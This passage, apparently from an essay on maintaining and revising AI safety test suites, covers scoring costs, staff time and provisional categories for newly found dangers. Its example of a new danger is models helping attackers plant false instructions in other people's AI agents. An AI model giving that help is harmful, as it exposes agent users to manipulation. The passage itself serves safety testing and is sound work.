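A test made of written questions takes little computing. The five archived models each answer 40 new items, for 200 answers in total. During the overlap, every new model answers 240 items instead of 220, or 9 percent more. Sorting 180 items twice, at two minutes per item each time, takes twelve hours.

Costs rise quickly if each item is a hacking task that takes a model hours and needs an expert to set up. The test maker could then run a random sample of the tasks on two or three archived models and accept a less certain result. If the old models are unavailable, it could still publish scores on the shared items, but it would not have discovered that fraud was getting worse before version 2.

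The bigger expense is staff time, especially for writing definitions, answering comments and keeping old software working. A large company or a government institute can afford this. A university group with two researchers may find it more realistic to revise less often, keep every answer and publish a table of movements.

Readers also have a harder time, because they get two sets of figures for a year when they wanted one. Some will compare the wrong columns no matter how the release note is worded.

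### When a new danger can't wait

A more serious objection is that this process could delay the response to a new danger. The proposal, comments and double scoring in the invented revision could easily take three months, and AI companies sometimes release several models in that time.

The test maker can start testing for something new before it finishes a revision. Suppose somebody finds during the comment period that models will help attackers plant false instructions in other people's AI agents. The test maker can open a provisional category the same day, with a new identifier, a one-sentence definition and ten test items. It publishes the results separately and leaves them out of the overall rate, so they don't affect the old series.

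While two versions of the test overlap, the provisional category could be used with both, just as WHO would issue emergency codes in both ICD-10 and ICD-11.

Ten test items are enough for a warning. If a model gives harmful help on three of them, its true rate of harmful help could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. That range is too wide to plot usefully, but a developer can strengthen the model's safeguards without knowing the exact rate. A more precise estimate is needed later, when people want to know whether the safeguards worked.

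The provisional category should be public, unlike Eticas's emerging categories, so that other testers can use it and criticize its definition. It also needs a date, perhaps a year away, by which the test maker must promote it, merge it into another category or retire it. Whatever the decision, the category keeps its identifier and gets a lineage record.

The objection is still partly right, because the people who can write good tests for a new danger are often the ones who would double-score the old tests. If they have time for only one job, they should write the new tests and postpone version 2. Version 1 will still work in the meantime, despite its faulty items.
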